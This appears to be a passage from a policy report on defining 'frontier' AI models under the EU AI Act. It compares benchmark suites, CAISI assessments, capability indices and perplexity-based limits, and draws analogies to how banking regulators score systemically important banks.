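| Average of the six benchmarks left after removing the disputed three | 91.8 | 87.2 | 87.8 |
| Lowest score | 71 | 46 | 32 |

V4 trails GPT-5.5 by about 14 points on the plain average and 20 when each domain counts equally. The gap grows because equal domain weights cut mathematics, where V4 is strong, from 33% to 20% of the score and raise the combined share of the three disputed tests from 33% to 50%. Those three tests account for nearly nine tenths of the 20-point gap.

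With Opus 4.6 as the reference, V4 matches on four of nine benchmarks, three of them in mathematics. On the fourth, FrontierScience, V4 leads by 2 points, which is less than the standard error of 3.1 points that CAISI later reported for V4's score. V4 would pass a rule requiring four matches but fail one requiring five. If a regulator first averaged the scores within each domain, V4 would match in two of the five domains, including science, where it would lead by only half a point.

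As long as all five domains are included, the verdict against Opus 4.6 hardly depends on their weights. If the other four domains share the remaining weight equally, V4 passes only when mathematics gets at least 79%. By comparison, Mistral Large needed a weight of just 28% on mathematics to match GPT-4o in the 33-model table from the 2025 proposal. DeepSeek and CAISI could therefore agree on almost any reasonable weights for these domains and still disagree about V4, because their dispute is about which tests to include.

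Whether V4 passes depends heavily on the reference model. V4 ties with GPT-5.5 on PUMaC and trails it on every other benchmark, so it would pass only if one match were enough. It scores at least as high as GPT-5.4 mini on all eight benchmarks they share, with two ties in the rounded scores. CAISI still treats V4 and GPT-5.4 mini as similar in capability because their estimates are only 51 points apart.

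### The assessment of GLM-5.2

In July 2026 CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June. CAISI (2026) found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cybersecurity capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Counting from those release dates, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall and about four months behind in cybersecurity.

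The tests changed between the two estimates, so the drop from eight months to six does not show that the Chinese lag shrank. The July suite covers cybersecurity, software, science and mathematics, but not abstract reasoning. CAISI fitted the overall scale to 15 benchmarks. Its appendix describes nine current capability benchmarks and six older ones, and ARC-AGI-2 is not among them.

Leaving out that domain can make a model look closer to the frontier. In the May table, it reduces V4's gap to GPT-5.5 from 20 points to 17, and its gap to Opus 4.6 from 7.7 points to 5.3. It could also have made GLM-5.2 look closer, but nobody can calculate by how much without that model's score on the puzzles.

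The July scores also show how counting can go wrong among recent models. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the scores and are not in CAISI's report. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are later Anthropic models.

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench | 57.2 | 40.7 | 38.1 | 21.4 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 65.6 | 70.5 | 48.4 | 39.3 |
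| PortBench | 80.1 | 78.0 | 60.7 | 41.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 89.6 | 81.0 | 87.1 | 75.3 |
| FrontierScience | 83.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 74.5 |
| GPQA-diamond | 92.9 | 95.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 98.6 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 97.7 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 95.5 |
| SMT 2025 | 95.0 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
| **Plain average** | **84.5** | **82.2** | **77.2** | **70.6** |
| **Matches with Mythos Preview** | **–** | **4** | **1** | **1** |

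Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 each match Mythos Preview on one benchmark, SMT, although the average scores of Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 are almost 7 points apart. SMT has 58 school competition problems, and Mythos Preview's own score on it has a standard error of 3.5 points. With GPT-5.5 as the reference, Opus 4.8 matches on three benchmarks and GLM-5.2 on none.

Neither Mythos Preview nor GPT-5.5 matches the other on every benchmark. An "all" rule that used either model as the reference would therefore place the other below the frontier, which few people would accept.

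Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI replied that it was significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.6 by only about 4 points. As with V4, the gap is much larger on the private programming test than on the public one.

The results also depended on the prompt. CAISI ran the mathematics benchmarks with Z.ai's prompt, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.8 on three of the nine benchmarks, two of them in mathematics, and with a 5% drop it would no longer match on either of those two.

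For the July capability tests, CAISI used versions of the three American models without system-level safeguards, to measure their full capabilities. Users of the public versions might get less help, particularly with hacking. This approach suits the AI Act, since the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to treat a model as less capable.

### Lag in months as a measure

A lag is easier to understand than a gap of 460 points, and it keeps its meaning as models improve. It also avoids one weakness of ability scales: the distances between models depend on the shape of the fitted curve. Stretching the scale changes those distances but not which earlier model a candidate equals, so the lag stays the same.

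This advantage disappears if the lag is calculated from trend lines. CAISI draws a straight line through each country's frontier models since the release of OpenAI's o1, when leading models began to reason before answering. Whether progress looks straight depends on the scale. The lines also have uncertainty bands, because each is fitted to a limited number of models.

The capability gap also does not grow steadily with the lag in months. In the May evaluation, Opus 4.6 was about two months old and 261 points behind GPT-5.5. GPT-5 was about eight months old and, if V4 is a good match for it, about 200 points below Opus 4.6. On these figures, the capability gap at a two-month lag is more than half the gap at an eight-month lag.

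The lag can exaggerate the gap when leading companies release few new models. Suppose they release nothing for eight months and a new model then equals their latest one. The new model is eight months behind by release date, but no released model is better, so it would clearly "match" the most advanced models under Article 3(64). The lag also depends on when companies release their models, so a provider that holds back a finished model for three months adds three months to its measured lag.

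A model's lag can also differ widely between skills, which a single figure doesn't show. Live in the Future, a site that comments on AI, suggested that V4 might be weeks behind in mathematics and more than a year behind in cybersecurity. It also pointed out that CAISI had not tested images, languages other than English or very long documents, although V4 can take in a million tokens. CAISI added none of these to its July suite, but it did report cybersecurity separately, and GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier there than it was overall. In a later joint evaluation with the UK's AI Security Institute, CAISI reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, about 11 points more than GLM-5.2.

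CAISI also defines "frontier" differently from the Act. It counts a model as frontier if the model's estimated ability exceeds that of every earlier model from the same country. V4 can therefore be a Chinese frontier model while trailing the American ones, whereas the Act makes no distinction by country. CAISI's definition would exclude an American model released a week after a slightly better American one. The Commission's phrase "amongst the most advanced models" allows for several models at the top, and the 5 to 15 providers the Code's drafters expected would be hard to reach if a model had to beat every earlier one to count.

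A regulator could still turn a lag into a yes-or-no test by setting a maximum lag. With a six-month limit, V4 would pass on DeepSeek's benchmarks and fail on CAISI's, while GLM-5.2 would be so close to the limit that the result might depend on the exact release dates.

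## Where published capability indices agree and disagree

Each CAISI report focuses on one new model, but several private organisations rank nearly all the leading models and update their rankings throughout the year. A regulator could therefore adopt a published ranking instead of building its own.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates a single ability from many benchmarks. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average. Its fifth version, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched on 27 October, has nine evaluations. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, uses prompts from visitors instead of fixed questions. Visitors read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

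| | ECI | Artificial Analysis index | Arena |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | 41 benchmarks in June 2026 | 9 evaluations | Votes on pairs of answers |
| Source of the weights | The statistical fit | The company's choice, 5% to 15% each | Whatever visitors happen to ask |
| Scale | Claude 3.5 Sonnet = 130, GPT-5 = 150 | 0 to 100 | A rating like those in chess |

In Epoch AI's data from 1 September, Claude Fable 5 leads with 162.5, ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro with 161.7 and Claude Opus 5 with 161.6. The 90% intervals extend about three points either way, so the order of these three models is uncertain. When version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index launched, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55.

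That one-point lead is weak evidence too, because several of the evaluations have few tasks. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 research tasks, and the physics test CritPt has 40 problems. If the tasks are treated as a random sample of similar tasks, Opus 5.5's total has a standard error of up to about 1.5 points, even without counting the ninth evaluation, AA-Briefcase. Some of this error would cancel out in a comparison of two models.

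AA-Briefcase gives models long office projects and rates them mainly by comparing their work in pairs. Artificial Analysis turns the rating into a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so the top rating of 1,812 becomes 65.6%. Dividing by a smaller number would give the test more influence on the total. The three judges are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which also have models in the ranking, though using a panel should limit favouritism. The ECI leaves out such ratings because, as Epoch AI explains, its method needs scores between 0 and 1.

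Score gaps on Arena differ in meaning from those on other indices because its chess-style scale measures how often people vote for one model over another. A 20-point lead means that a model wins about 53% of votes against its rival, and a 5-point lead means 50.7%. The votes reflect what people like in an answer, which may include its tone and layout.

### Nine models in the same weeks

On 17 July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) published scores for nine models that also appear in Epoch AI's September data. The newest, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had been released the day before. The table leaves out Arena because ratings from the same weeks were not available.

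| Model | ECI | Behind leader | Artificial Analysis (version 4.1) | Behind leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – | 60 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 1.4 | 59 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 158.9 | 3.6 | 55 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 4.8 | 56 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 57 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 156.2 | 6.3 | 51 | 9 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 8.2 | 51 | 9 |
| Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 8.6 | 54 | 6 |
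| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | 152.0 | 10.5 | 51 | 9 |

The two indices agree fairly well, with a correlation of 0.87. They put 28 of the 36 model pairs in the same order and five in the opposite order, and the other three pairs tie on the Artificial Analysis index. The scores happen to be about equally spread on both indices, so a 5-point distance is roughly as demanding on one as on the other.

| Maximum distance from the leader | Models that pass on the ECI | Models that pass on the Artificial Analysis index |
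| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 points | Sol | Sol, Kimi K3 |
| 5 points | Sol, Terra, Opus 4.8 | Sol, Terra, Opus 4.8, Kimi K3 |
| 8 points | Sol, Terra, Opus 4.8, Kimi K3, Luna | Sol, Terra, Opus 4.8, Kimi K3, Grok 4.5 |
| 10 points | All except GLM-5.2 | All |

With a 5-point limit, the indices disagree only about Kimi K3, which misses the limit by 0.15 points on the ECI. If the errors in the ECI estimates for Kimi K3 and Fable 5 are independent, the probability that Kimi K3 is truly within 5 points of Fable 5 is about 48%. The ECI is too imprecise to show which side of the limit Kimi K3 falls on, so the indices don't really contradict each other.

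The two indices disagreed more about the next release, Claude Opus 5, which came out on 24 July. It took first place on the Artificial Analysis index, with 63 in early August, but on the ECI it was 0.9 points behind Fable 5. With the top score at 63, only Fable 5 and Sol would still be within 5 points on the Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3, Opus 4.8 and Terra would have lost frontier parity there within weeks, while nothing would have changed on the ECI.

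Epoch AI's data cover many more models than these nine, so they show how many companies each limit would include. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have models within 5 points of Fable 5. A limit of 6 points adds Moonshot AI and Google, 7 adds Alibaba and xAI, and 8 adds DeepSeek and Meta. The limit would have to be just over 6 points to include at least five companies, the lower end of the range that the Code's drafters expected. That is about five months of progress at the frontier's average rate of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. The best model from the French developer Mistral AI is 20 points behind Fable 5.

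The ECI values also fit CAISI's findings. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.2, close to GPT-5's 150, and GLM-5.2 is 1.3 points below GPT-5.2. But Epoch AI warns that open-weight developers may optimise harder for benchmarks, in which case the real gap is larger than the difference in scores.

### What changes with a new version

The September ECI data only cover models up to mid-August, so the autumn models can only be compared on the Artificial Analysis index, which was changing quickly. Version 4.0 started in January 2026 with ten evaluations. By version 5, the index had dropped six of them and replaced the other four with newer editions. It dropped MMLU-Pro in January and GPQA-diamond in September, two of the four benchmarks in the formula proposed to the Commission in 2025.

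Most of the last step, from version 4.3 to version 5, took place within two months:

| Evaluation | What it tests | Version 4.3, September | Version 5, October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% | 15% |
| GDPval-AA | Professional tasks | 10% | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 5% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions on long documents | 10% | 5% |
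| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a command line | 10% | 10% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | – | 15% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 10% | – |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks on a command line | – | 15% |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 10% | 10% (harder subset) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Difficult academic questions | 10% | 10% (refined version) |
| AA-Omniscience | Knowledge and avoiding false answers | 15% | 15% (revised) |
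| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 5% | – |

Opus 5.5 scored 58 on both versions, as the version 4.3.2 results in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* show. The best open-weight model fell from 3 points behind the leader to 12. With a 10-point limit, an open-weight model would have been at the frontier on the old version, and none would have been on the new one. (The top model in this group, Kimi K3.1 Pro, counts as open-weight because Moonshot AI had promised to release the weights. Among models whose weights were already out, the best scored 32.)

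Four evaluations that together carry half the total weight account for nearly all of Kimi K3.1 Pro's deficit. The last column shows the difference multiplied by the weight. Kimi's FrontierCode score comes from 杨 (2026), *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*.

| Evaluation | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
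| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 |
| HLE-Diamond (the refined exam) | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| CritPt, harder subset | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

Together these four evaluations account for 11.5 of the 12 points separating the two models, so the models are almost level on the other half of the index. All four were new or revised in version 5. As with DeepSeek V4, the conclusion depends on which tests are included.

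Less contamination may be part of the explanation, since version 5 is the first to put most of its weight (60%) on private questions or answers. But HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science are public, and they account for 6.9 of the 11.5 points. Difficulty probably matters too. The full CritPt set has 70 problems, and the harder subset leaves out the 30 that seven frontier models always solved. If Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro both solve those 30, their 16-point gap on the subset would be 9 points on the full set.

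A regulator couldn't use a fixed number as the cut-off, because scores are not comparable between versions of the Artificial Analysis index. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) lists Opus 4.8 at 61.4 in early June, under version 4.0. In July, under version 4.1, it scored 56. A cut-off of 60 would have included Opus 5 in August and excluded the later Opus 5.5 in October. Artificial Analysis now also publishes a Progress Index, meant to track capability on one continuous scale.

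Even a change of graders can change a model's score. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade some of the answers and updated one benchmark. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. ECI scores also change over time. In the one case where two values are easy to compare, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by less than a point, from 153.99 in an earlier Epoch AI analysis to 153.06 in September.

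A larger difference comes from the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, which is below the maximum-effort score of Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's smaller model. A regulator that wanted to know what a model can do would have to specify the highest setting, because otherwise a provider could submit accurate results from a lower one.

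### Muse Wonder

Meta introduced Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full on 12 October 2026, and claimed state-of-the-art results on agent tasks. In November, Muse Wonder scored 44 on the Artificial Analysis index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. This 21-point gap does not quite contradict Meta's claim.

The score of 44 is for Muse Wonder, not the Full version. Meta made its claim before Fable 5.2 came out in November. The leader in October was Opus 5.5 with 58, 14 points ahead of Muse Wonder. This timing would matter under the AI Act, because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. If parity required 75% of the leader's score, Muse Wonder would have passed against Opus 5.5, with 76%, and failed against Fable 5.2, with 68%.

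Muse Wonder Full leads one of the nine evaluations, GDP.pdf, which consists of questions about long professional documents. It fully met the criteria in 33% of attempts. The model gets no tools, so this is not an agent task, and other companies' models lead all the agent evaluations. The index therefore gives little support to Meta's claim, although Meta may have used different agent tests. GDP.pdf has a weight of 5%, so the result adds 1.65 points to Muse Wonder Full's total, compared with the 3.3 it would have added under version 4.3.

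Muse Wonder Full would be at the frontier under a different rule that required a model to match the best score on only one test. Six models from five companies lead at least one evaluation in version 5 and would pass, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the top score on Terminal-Bench 4.0. No model would pass if it had to match the best score on every test.

### An index as a ruler for published research

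In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used these indices to measure how far academic studies lag behind the frontier. They searched a database of scholarly work for papers about language models from January 2022 to April 2026, found 112,303 candidates, and kept 18,574 that evaluate models. They compared the ECI of the models in each paper with the highest ECI publicly available at the time of the test. They used Arena ratings and the Artificial Analysis index as alternative scales.

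The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 scored papers, and it grew by about 4 points a year. Among the 746 scored papers that state when the tests took place, the median was 3.52 points. Estimated test dates may therefore account for much of the larger gap, although researchers who report their dates may also choose newer models.

The choice of scale affects some of these findings more than others. No model can be ahead of a frontier defined as the best available model, so the median gap is positive on any scale as long as fewer than half the papers test the leader. A positive median gap is therefore little evidence that the scales agree. The size of the gap and its yearly growth are harder to carry over from one scale to another, because they depend on a point meaning the same thing in 2022 and 2026. The ECI is designed to keep that meaning constant, while the contents of the Artificial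 Analysis index change several times a year.

If a regulator filled a table with scores from academic papers, most of the scores would be for models that were already behind the frontier when the researchers tested them. The table would often lack the test settings too, because only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models disclose whether reasoning was on or off.

### One yardstick instead of many

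In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Using perplexity would avoid most of the choices above, because there would be no need to choose tests or set weights.

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A lower loss means better prediction. The geometric mean of *p* is 37% at a loss of 0.99 and 47% at a loss of 0.76.

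The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's private code, and that the company's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The proposal is meant to pace development, not to classify models under the AI Act, but both require a capability measure that works across companies.

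Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, the first stage of training. But loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives several of Kaplan's figures, and the last column below adds Epoch AI's values for the same models.

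| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index | ECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, yet they are about 14 points apart on the ECI, or a year of progress at the recent rate. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but is well behind o3 on both indices. If o3 were the reference model, GPT-4.5 would exceed it under a rule based on loss. This is the strongest objection to using loss to decide whether a model matches the frontier, because Article 3(64) concerns what models can do, and much of that comes from reinforcement learning.

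Kaplan's other two objections are that developers can shift the number by changing how they set up training or format the test, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous path.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, the ECI rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. On that estimate, a cap would slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models, especially once a cap gave companies a reason to improve their models in other ways.

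Comparing loss between companies is also difficult because each one measures it on its own private code. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, attributes the difficulty to Anthropic splitting text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers the loss per token. If a company's system produced 30% more tokens from the same text, a loss of 0.99 would become 0.76 without any better prediction. That drop is as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to the models that solved open problems. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would correct for the difference in token counts, but the companies would still need a common set of test files that none of them had trained on.

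Perplexity might work better as a supplement to the compute threshold. A provider can measure it before reinforcement learning starts, and it reflects improvements in pretraining that a count of operations misses. For the comparison with the most advanced models, Kaplan recommends measuring several things, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anyone who used these measurements to set a single limit would again have to decide how to combine them.

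## How bank and economic regulators turn many indicators into one classification

Banking supervisors faced a similar problem before AI regulators did. A bank can be huge but simple, or much smaller but essential to how other banks hold securities and make payments. In either case, supervisors have to make a single judgment about whether its failure would damage the world economy. If they think it would, they classify it as a global systemically important bank (G-SIB), which must hold extra capital to absorb losses.

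The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors that sets international minimum standards, designed the scoring method. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation between countries, publishes the resulting list each November. It identified the first group of banks in 2011, according to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). The 2026 list, published on 25 November, has the same 29 banks as the year before, according to 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026).

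### The Basel score

The standard, set out in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, uses 13 indicators in five categories. Each category has a weight of 20%. Four of them are size, cross-border activity, interconnectedness and complexity. The fifth, substitutability, covers services that other banks would struggle to take over. The score for each indicator is the bank's share of a total:

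indicator score = 10,000 × bank's amount / total for all banks in the sample

A bank with 3% of the total for an indicator gets 300 points on it. Each category's score is the average of its indicators, and the overall score is the average of the five categories, rounded to a whole number. A bank with 130 points or more is a global systemically important bank (G-SIB). G-SIBs are sorted into groups 100 points wide, which determine how much extra capital they must hold, starting at 1% of risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for how risky they are). A bank with €200 billion of these assets must hold €2 billion more capital if its score rises from 129 to 130.

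The sample is the 75 largest banks, plus any others that were G-SIBs the year before or that national supervisors add. That makes about 80 banks, so the average score is around 125, just below the cut-off.

Because scores are shares of the sample's total, the cut-off keeps up with the growth of banking even though the Committee set it using data from the end of 2012. Size is measured by total exposures, which grew by 69% across the sample between the end of 2013 and the end of 2024, so a bank had to grow as much to keep its size score. US regulators also use a second score with fixed coefficients, which does not adjust automatically. In a March 2026 notice on govinfo, they proposed updating the coefficients and then adjusting them every year for growth and inflation. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations has the same weakness, because it does not adjust automatically either.

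### One bank's score

The next table shows scores for an invented bank that specialises in custody (holding securities for clients). The sample totals are real end-2024 figures from the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. Amounts are in billions of euros.

| Category | Indicator | Invented bank | Sample total | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | Total exposures | 560 | 112,282 | 49.9 |
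| Cross-border activity | Claims | 80 | 26,525 | 30.2 |
| Cross-border activity | Liabilities | 65 | 21,778 | 29.8 |
| Interconnectedness | Assets within the financial system | 25 | 11,305 | 22.1 |
| Interconnectedness | Liabilities within the financial system | 35 | 11,117 | 31.5 |
| Interconnectedness | Securities outstanding | 20 | 20,204 | 9.9 |
| Substitutability | Assets under custody | 34,000 | 227,864 | 1,492.1 |
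| Substitutability | Payments | 69,000 | 3,448,906 | 200.1 |
| Substitutability | Underwriting | 46 | 9,105 | 50.5 |
| Substitutability | Trading volume, bonds | 2,427 | 242,670 | 100.0 |
| Substitutability | Trading volume, shares and other securities | 2,509 | 250,876 | 100.0 |
| Complexity | Over-the-counter derivatives | 8,000 | 715,872 | 111.8 |
| Complexity | Assets that are hard to value (Level 3) | 0.8 | 756 | 10.6 |
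| Complexity | Securities held for trading or sale | 20 | 4,445 | 45.0 |

The two trading rows form one indicator. In the substitutability category, custody and payments each count twice as much as underwriting or trading volume. The bank scores 589 points in this category, but the Committee caps it at 500. The other category scores are 50 for size, 30 for cross-border activity, 21 for interconnectedness and 56 for complexity. With the cap applied, the five scores average 131, so the bank is a G-SIB in the lowest group.

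Without the cap it would score 149. The Committee added the cap after finding in 2013 that substitutability had a greater effect than intended on the results for banks dominant in custody, payments or underwriting. Paruolo and colleagues measured the same kind of gap between stated and effective weights in other indices. The cap limits compensation without removing it, since custody alone can still add up to 100 points to the bank's total. A regulator could cap coding scores in the same way if it worried that one very strong skill would lift a model above the threshold.

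If the bank scored 129, supervisors could still add it to the list. The Basel Committee expects such cases to be rare and requires documented, verifiable reasons. The reasons must concern the damage a failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. Supervisors must also ignore how well the bank's home country could manage the failure.

The standard of proof also depends on who proposes the change. A home supervisor needs stronger reasons to propose a lower capital requirement for its own bank than a higher one, while a foreign supervisor needs stronger reasons to propose a higher one.

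### The EU versions

The EU put its version of the global method into Delegated Regulation 1222/2014. The regulation, as reproduced by Eurlexa, requires the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's banking regulator, to identify a sample of the 75 largest institutions, taking the Basel sample into account. National authorities score their banks every year and must give written reasons when they use judgment to change a result. Article 51(3) of the AI Act also provides for delegated acts, so the regulation is a precedent for putting a scoring formula in one.

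A second EU class, "other systemically important institutions" (O-SIIs), covers banks that matter to one country or to the Union. *Title VII Prudential Supervision* of the Capital Requirements Directive bases this classification on size, importance for the economy, cross-border activity and interconnectedness, and leaves the method to EBA guidelines. In the Swedish version of the guidelines, published by Finland's financial supervisor, Finanssivalvonta, the calculation resembles the Basel one, except that the total covers only institutions in the same country. A bank with 350 points or more is an O-SII, though authorities can raise that threshold to as much as 425. They can also use judgment to add banks below the threshold.

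A bank needs an average share of 3.5% of its national market (350 points) to be an O-SII and 1.3% of the global sample to be a G-SIB, so a fairly small bank can be an O-SII in a small country. Estonia designates every bank with at least 350 points, according to the compliance table for the EBA's *Guidelines on the criteria for the assessment of O-SIIs*.

Banks scored by the same method still faced inconsistent capital requirements, because national authorities set those requirements. In 2020 the EBA reported that one authority applied the maximum extra requirement of 2% to a bank with 742 points, while others set rates near zero for banks with relatively high scores. The AI Act avoids most of this problem, since the Commission classifies the models and the same basic duties apply to all.

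### Shrinking for the reporting date

Most of the Basel indicators are amounts on the last day of the financial year. Suppose the invented bank cuts its derivatives by 30% just before that date and restores them in January. Its score falls from 131 to 129, so it leaves the class even though it was just as important for most of the year.

Supervisors call this window-dressing. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024) looked for causal evidence of it in *Banks’ window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, using data from a quantitative impact study, in which banks supply figures so that supervisors can test a rule. Window-dressing is hard to isolate because banks may also shrink in December for other reasons, such as quiet markets and taxes that depend on year-end balance sheets. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’* reports that window-dressing by G-SIBs explained about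 half of the year-end contractions. Banks made especially large adjustments in derivatives.

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) calls the practice "unacceptable". The Committee's consultation proposed replacing year-end amounts with averages over the year, and the Committee saw benefits in calculating those averages from daily figures. With daily averaging, if the invented bank cut its derivatives for only the last ten days of the year, its score would fall by 0.06 points instead of 2.2, and it would remain a G-SIB.

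Three industry associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, replied that they did not believe the proposal rested on robust evidence. They represent firms that would have to collect the extra data. Still, any such estimate depends on a judgement about what the banks would have done without the scoring rule, which nobody can observe, so the estimate of half is best read as a rough figure.

Window-dressing is probably easier with benchmarks. A provider might lower a model's score just by changing the test settings, whereas a bank has to unwind contracts and pay to do so. Averaging scores over time wouldn't prevent this, because the model is the same every day. The closest equivalent to averaging is the regulator's power to rerun the tests, which the 2025 proposal includes.

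### The EU's macroeconomic scoreboard

Under the Macroeconomic Imbalance Procedure, the Commission checks every EU country each year for economic problems that could spread, such as excessive debt or a housing boom. The procedure's scoreboard has 13 indicators, each with its own threshold, such as 60% of GDP for government debt. It doesn't weight the indicators or combine them into a total score.

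Crossing a threshold has no automatic consequence. Regulation 1176/2011, which set up the procedure, forbids drawing conclusions from a mechanical reading of the indicators. The European Commission instead makes what it calls an "economic reading", which includes forecasts and, according to its *Alert Mechanism Report* page, indicators outside the scoreboard. It then decides which countries need an in-depth review, and it can find an imbalance only through that review.

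The European Commission's *Alert Mechanism Report 2026* (2025) shows why applying the thresholds mechanically would have worked badly. In 2024, after several years of high inflation, 24 of the 27 countries exceeded the threshold for growth in unit labour costs (the cost of labour per unit of output). Every country was beyond at least one threshold. The Commission chose seven for review, all of which it had found to have imbalances the previous spring.

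The table shows how many thresholds each of those seven crossed, and does the same for two countries that the Commission did not select. The counts come from applying the scoreboard's thresholds to the Commission's data for 2024, and are not the Commission's own. The outcomes come from the European Commission's *2026 Spring Semester Package presents a roadmap for advancing economic resilience* (2026).

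| Country | Thresholds crossed, out of 13 | In-depth review | Outcome in June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyprus | 6 | No | – |
| Netherlands | 6 | Yes | No longer has imbalances |
| Belgium | 5 | No | – |
| Greece | 5 | Yes | No longer has imbalances |
| Slovakia | 5 | Yes | Imbalances |
| Sweden | 4 | Yes | No longer has imbalances |
| Hungary | 3 | Yes | Imbalances |
| Romania | 3 | Yes | Excessive imbalances |
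| Italy | 1 | Yes | Imbalances |

The three countries that the Commission cleared had crossed an average of five thresholds, compared with three for the four countries it did not clear. Seven countries are too few to show that crossing more thresholds makes clearance more likely, but the number crossed clearly didn't decide the outcome. Italy crossed only one threshold, but its government debt was 135% of GDP, and a count doesn't reflect the size of that debt. Part of Romania's main problem was a large budget deficit, which the count also leaves out because it isn't among the 13 indicators.

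Because of this flexibility, a country can't work out its result from the published figures. The next report, published on 24 November 2026, named five countries at risk, according to *欧盟“点名”5个成员国存在经济失衡风险* (李, 2026). Companies facing legal duties and fines would have good reason to want a more predictable method.

### What could carry over to AI models

Basel's data rules may be more useful to an AI regulator than its formula. Every bank with exposures above €200 billion must publish the 13 indicators, even if it scores far below the cut-off, and all banks use the same definitions. The Basel Committee also publishes the totals and thresholds, so anyone can repeat the calculation. The AI Act has no equivalent duty to report a common set of benchmark scores, which is one reason tables of AI scores have so many gaps.

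A rule also fixes the sample before anyone calculates the scores, though its membership varies from year to year. An AI regulator could define its comparison group similarly, for example as every general-purpose model released in the previous 12 months by providers above a certain size. It could not then add or drop a model to change a particular candidate's classification.

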